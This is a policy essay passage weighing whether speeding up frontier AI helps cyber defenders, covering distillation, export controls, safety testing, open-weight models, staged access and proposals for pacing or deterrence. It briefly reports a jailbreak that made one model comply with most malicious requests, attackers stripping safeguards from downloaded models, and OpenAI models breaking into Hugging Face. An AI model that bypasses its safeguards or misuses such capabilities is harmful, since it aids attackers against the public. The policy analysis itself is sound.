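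Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the most direct way a leader's progress helps its followers. As the leader's model improves, so do the answers its followers can train on. Meserole warned Congress that distillation copies the abilities without the safeguards, and that criminals can freely use the resulting model if the follower publishes it.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. Anthropic lists it, along with talent and loopholes in the export controls, among the reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed close. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who called it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard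 technique.

Ding doubts that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, and cites a warning that Anthropic's broad language about it could hurt American AI development. Ding also asks whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books is the right one to complain. The point about hypocrisy is fair, but it is irrelevant to how well distillation works.

If the US official is right, *s* is well above zero for any model the leader sells to the public. It should be lower for a model that only selected defenders can use, because a follower has fewer ways to query it. But the leading companies can't withhold all their models for long, because they need customers to pay for the next one.

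A rival may also respond to the news alone. Anthropic quotes a Chinese analyst who wrote after the Mythos announcement that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents this as a sign of how much Mythos had changed the situation, but a government that reasons this way can also talk itself into a security dilemma.

China may not be able to act on the alarm quickly. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the export controls. Ding replies that the controls may still speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. That speedup would matter little if the race ended in 2028, but a great deal if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power.

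### What haste could cost

There is some evidence that American companies take more precautions than Chinese ones. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common jailbreak, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Tan's saviour premium, the extra reason to race that comes from trusting oneself more than one's rival, therefore has some basis in this case. But the less careful models still exist even if America leads, and the lead protects people from them only if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

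The careful side can also make serious mistakes. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models before they broke into Hugging Face. A company in a hurry has less time to catch such mistakes in testing. Frontier models are also general, so a model rushed out to help programmers fix software may be better at biology too, where defences take much longer to build. After the anthrax letters, the United States gave thousands more people access to dangerous germs for the sake of protection.

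Anthropic wants a large lead partly because it expects a close race to make companies skip safety work and governments avoid regulation. Ding is not convinced that a large lead is safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues, who wrote that more competitors can sometimes reduce the danger. That passage is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. Their finding that a team cuts corners when it knows a rival is close behind supports Anthropic's view.

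A harder problem for Anthropic's case is that nobody may be willing to give up any of the lead for safety testing. If every month counts, a month of testing always looks like a loss, however long the lead is.

The harm a delay does to defenders depends on its length. If a government review kept a model from them for 30 days, they would have about six of the original seven months left. The 90 days in the first draft of Trump's June order would leave about four, which is only just enough for the faster organisation in the example. So Sacks had a point about the longer period. But the government can run its tests while the company runs its own, and then the review might not delay defenders at all.

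In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri argues against the wider idea that countries should give up safety rules to win the race. Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri rejects the first assumption because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is a good argument against permanently giving up safety rules for lasting dominance. It is weaker against McGuire, who wants a lead only long enough to repair the country's networks and expects to repeat the effort.

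Abiri's assessment of how regulation affects developers relies partly on research about environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation. Rules that let a government block a new model could slow developers much more, but the United States had no such law to remove. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that too much regulation is the reason. His denial is hard to dispute, because the United States still had no federal statute on frontier AI in December 2026.

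Some people who want much more AI in cyber defence do not accept the case for building frontier AI faster. CSIS urges a rapid national effort to give defenders frontier models, and supports the 30-day review. But it says the Trump administration's view that fast innovation is essential to outcompete China "has not been substantiated".

### What a crackdown could cost

Restrictions can hurt defenders too. Saxe argues that attackers can download models only a few months behind the best ones and remove the safeguards, so they have little reason to use a commercial model whose owner monitors them. If so, limiting commercial models would mostly take tools away from defenders. The June export controls had this effect for 18 days, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone.

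Anthropic's own reports contradict part of this argument, because they show that spies and criminals kept using Claude in 2025 and 2026. But Anthropic could catch them only because they were using its model, and no one would have been monitoring them if a restriction had pushed them to a downloaded one.

Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because otherwise much of the democratic world may come to run its computers with Chinese models that the Chinese government could influence. McGuire shares the goal of helping defenders but wants to keep American models out of Chinese hands, which is impossible once anyone can download them.

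In July Saxe also observed that AI had mostly made familiar attacks more efficient and had not yet caused a crisis. If that is right, there is less need for either an emergency crackdown or an emergency acceleration. In any case, the fear of depriving defenders of AI is a reason to keep existing models available to them, which a government could do while still limiting how fast companies train new ones.

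### Other ways to favour defenders

Staged access gives defenders a head start without anyone building the next model sooner. Lawfare describes Mythos as "in some ways, easy to deal with" because important software makers such as Mozilla could use it privately first. Defenders would have no head start if a company published an equally capable open-weight model without warning.

Somebody also has to decide who gets access to which model. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* objects that if officials pick the models that defenders use, developers will focus on pleasing officials. Computing power is another limit. Sacks suggested in the spring that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber might be the first such model that defenders "actually get to use", because Mythos was in short supply.

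Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a more general approach in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They argue that governments and funders should delay technologies that increase risk and advance those that reduce it, such as safety features, defences and safer substitutes. In cyber security, this could mean funding automatic testing of patches before funding better ways to write exploits. Brockman reports that OpenAI is starting to train models specifically to write secure code, and that the models' skill in mathematics could help prove that software is secure. But a general model gets better at attack and defence together, so a developer can favour defence more easily in what it builds around the model than in the model itself.

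Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls a related idea *defensive acceleration*. In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argues for speeding up protective technologies, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software, and prefers those that do not concentrate power in a few hands. Staged access fits that preference poorly, because a few companies decide who receives protection. Defensive acceleration also does not require faster frontier AI. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin proposed making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that were not enough, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

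Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely more on threats. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world with AI, by hacking the project or even bombing its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A very large lead could therefore endanger the leader, because rivals would have a reason to attack before it became permanent. Criminals have no such projects to sabotage, so the plan adds nonproliferation, under which governments would track advanced chips, protect models from theft and encourage companies to block malicious users.

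This strategy would restrain a bid for dominance, but it would not end the race. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to adopt AI weapons and build more chips at home. To make the threat of sabotage credible, each state would need to build good hacking tools and keep improving them, which is itself a capability build-up. States could also misjudge how close a rival was to success and attack too early.

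Some employees of frontier AI companies would rather all developers slowed down together. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. One reason they give is that society may need time to develop security measures. In September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) quoted the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The following month, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* included both defending computer networks and pacing frontier development in the same plan.

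In the example, if both sides halve their pace, the lag doubles to fourteen months, and even the slower organisation finishes its repairs in time. But if only the leader slowed down and got its model two months later, the lag would shrink to five months. The signatories recognise that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world does not yet have the tools to control the pace of all of them at once.
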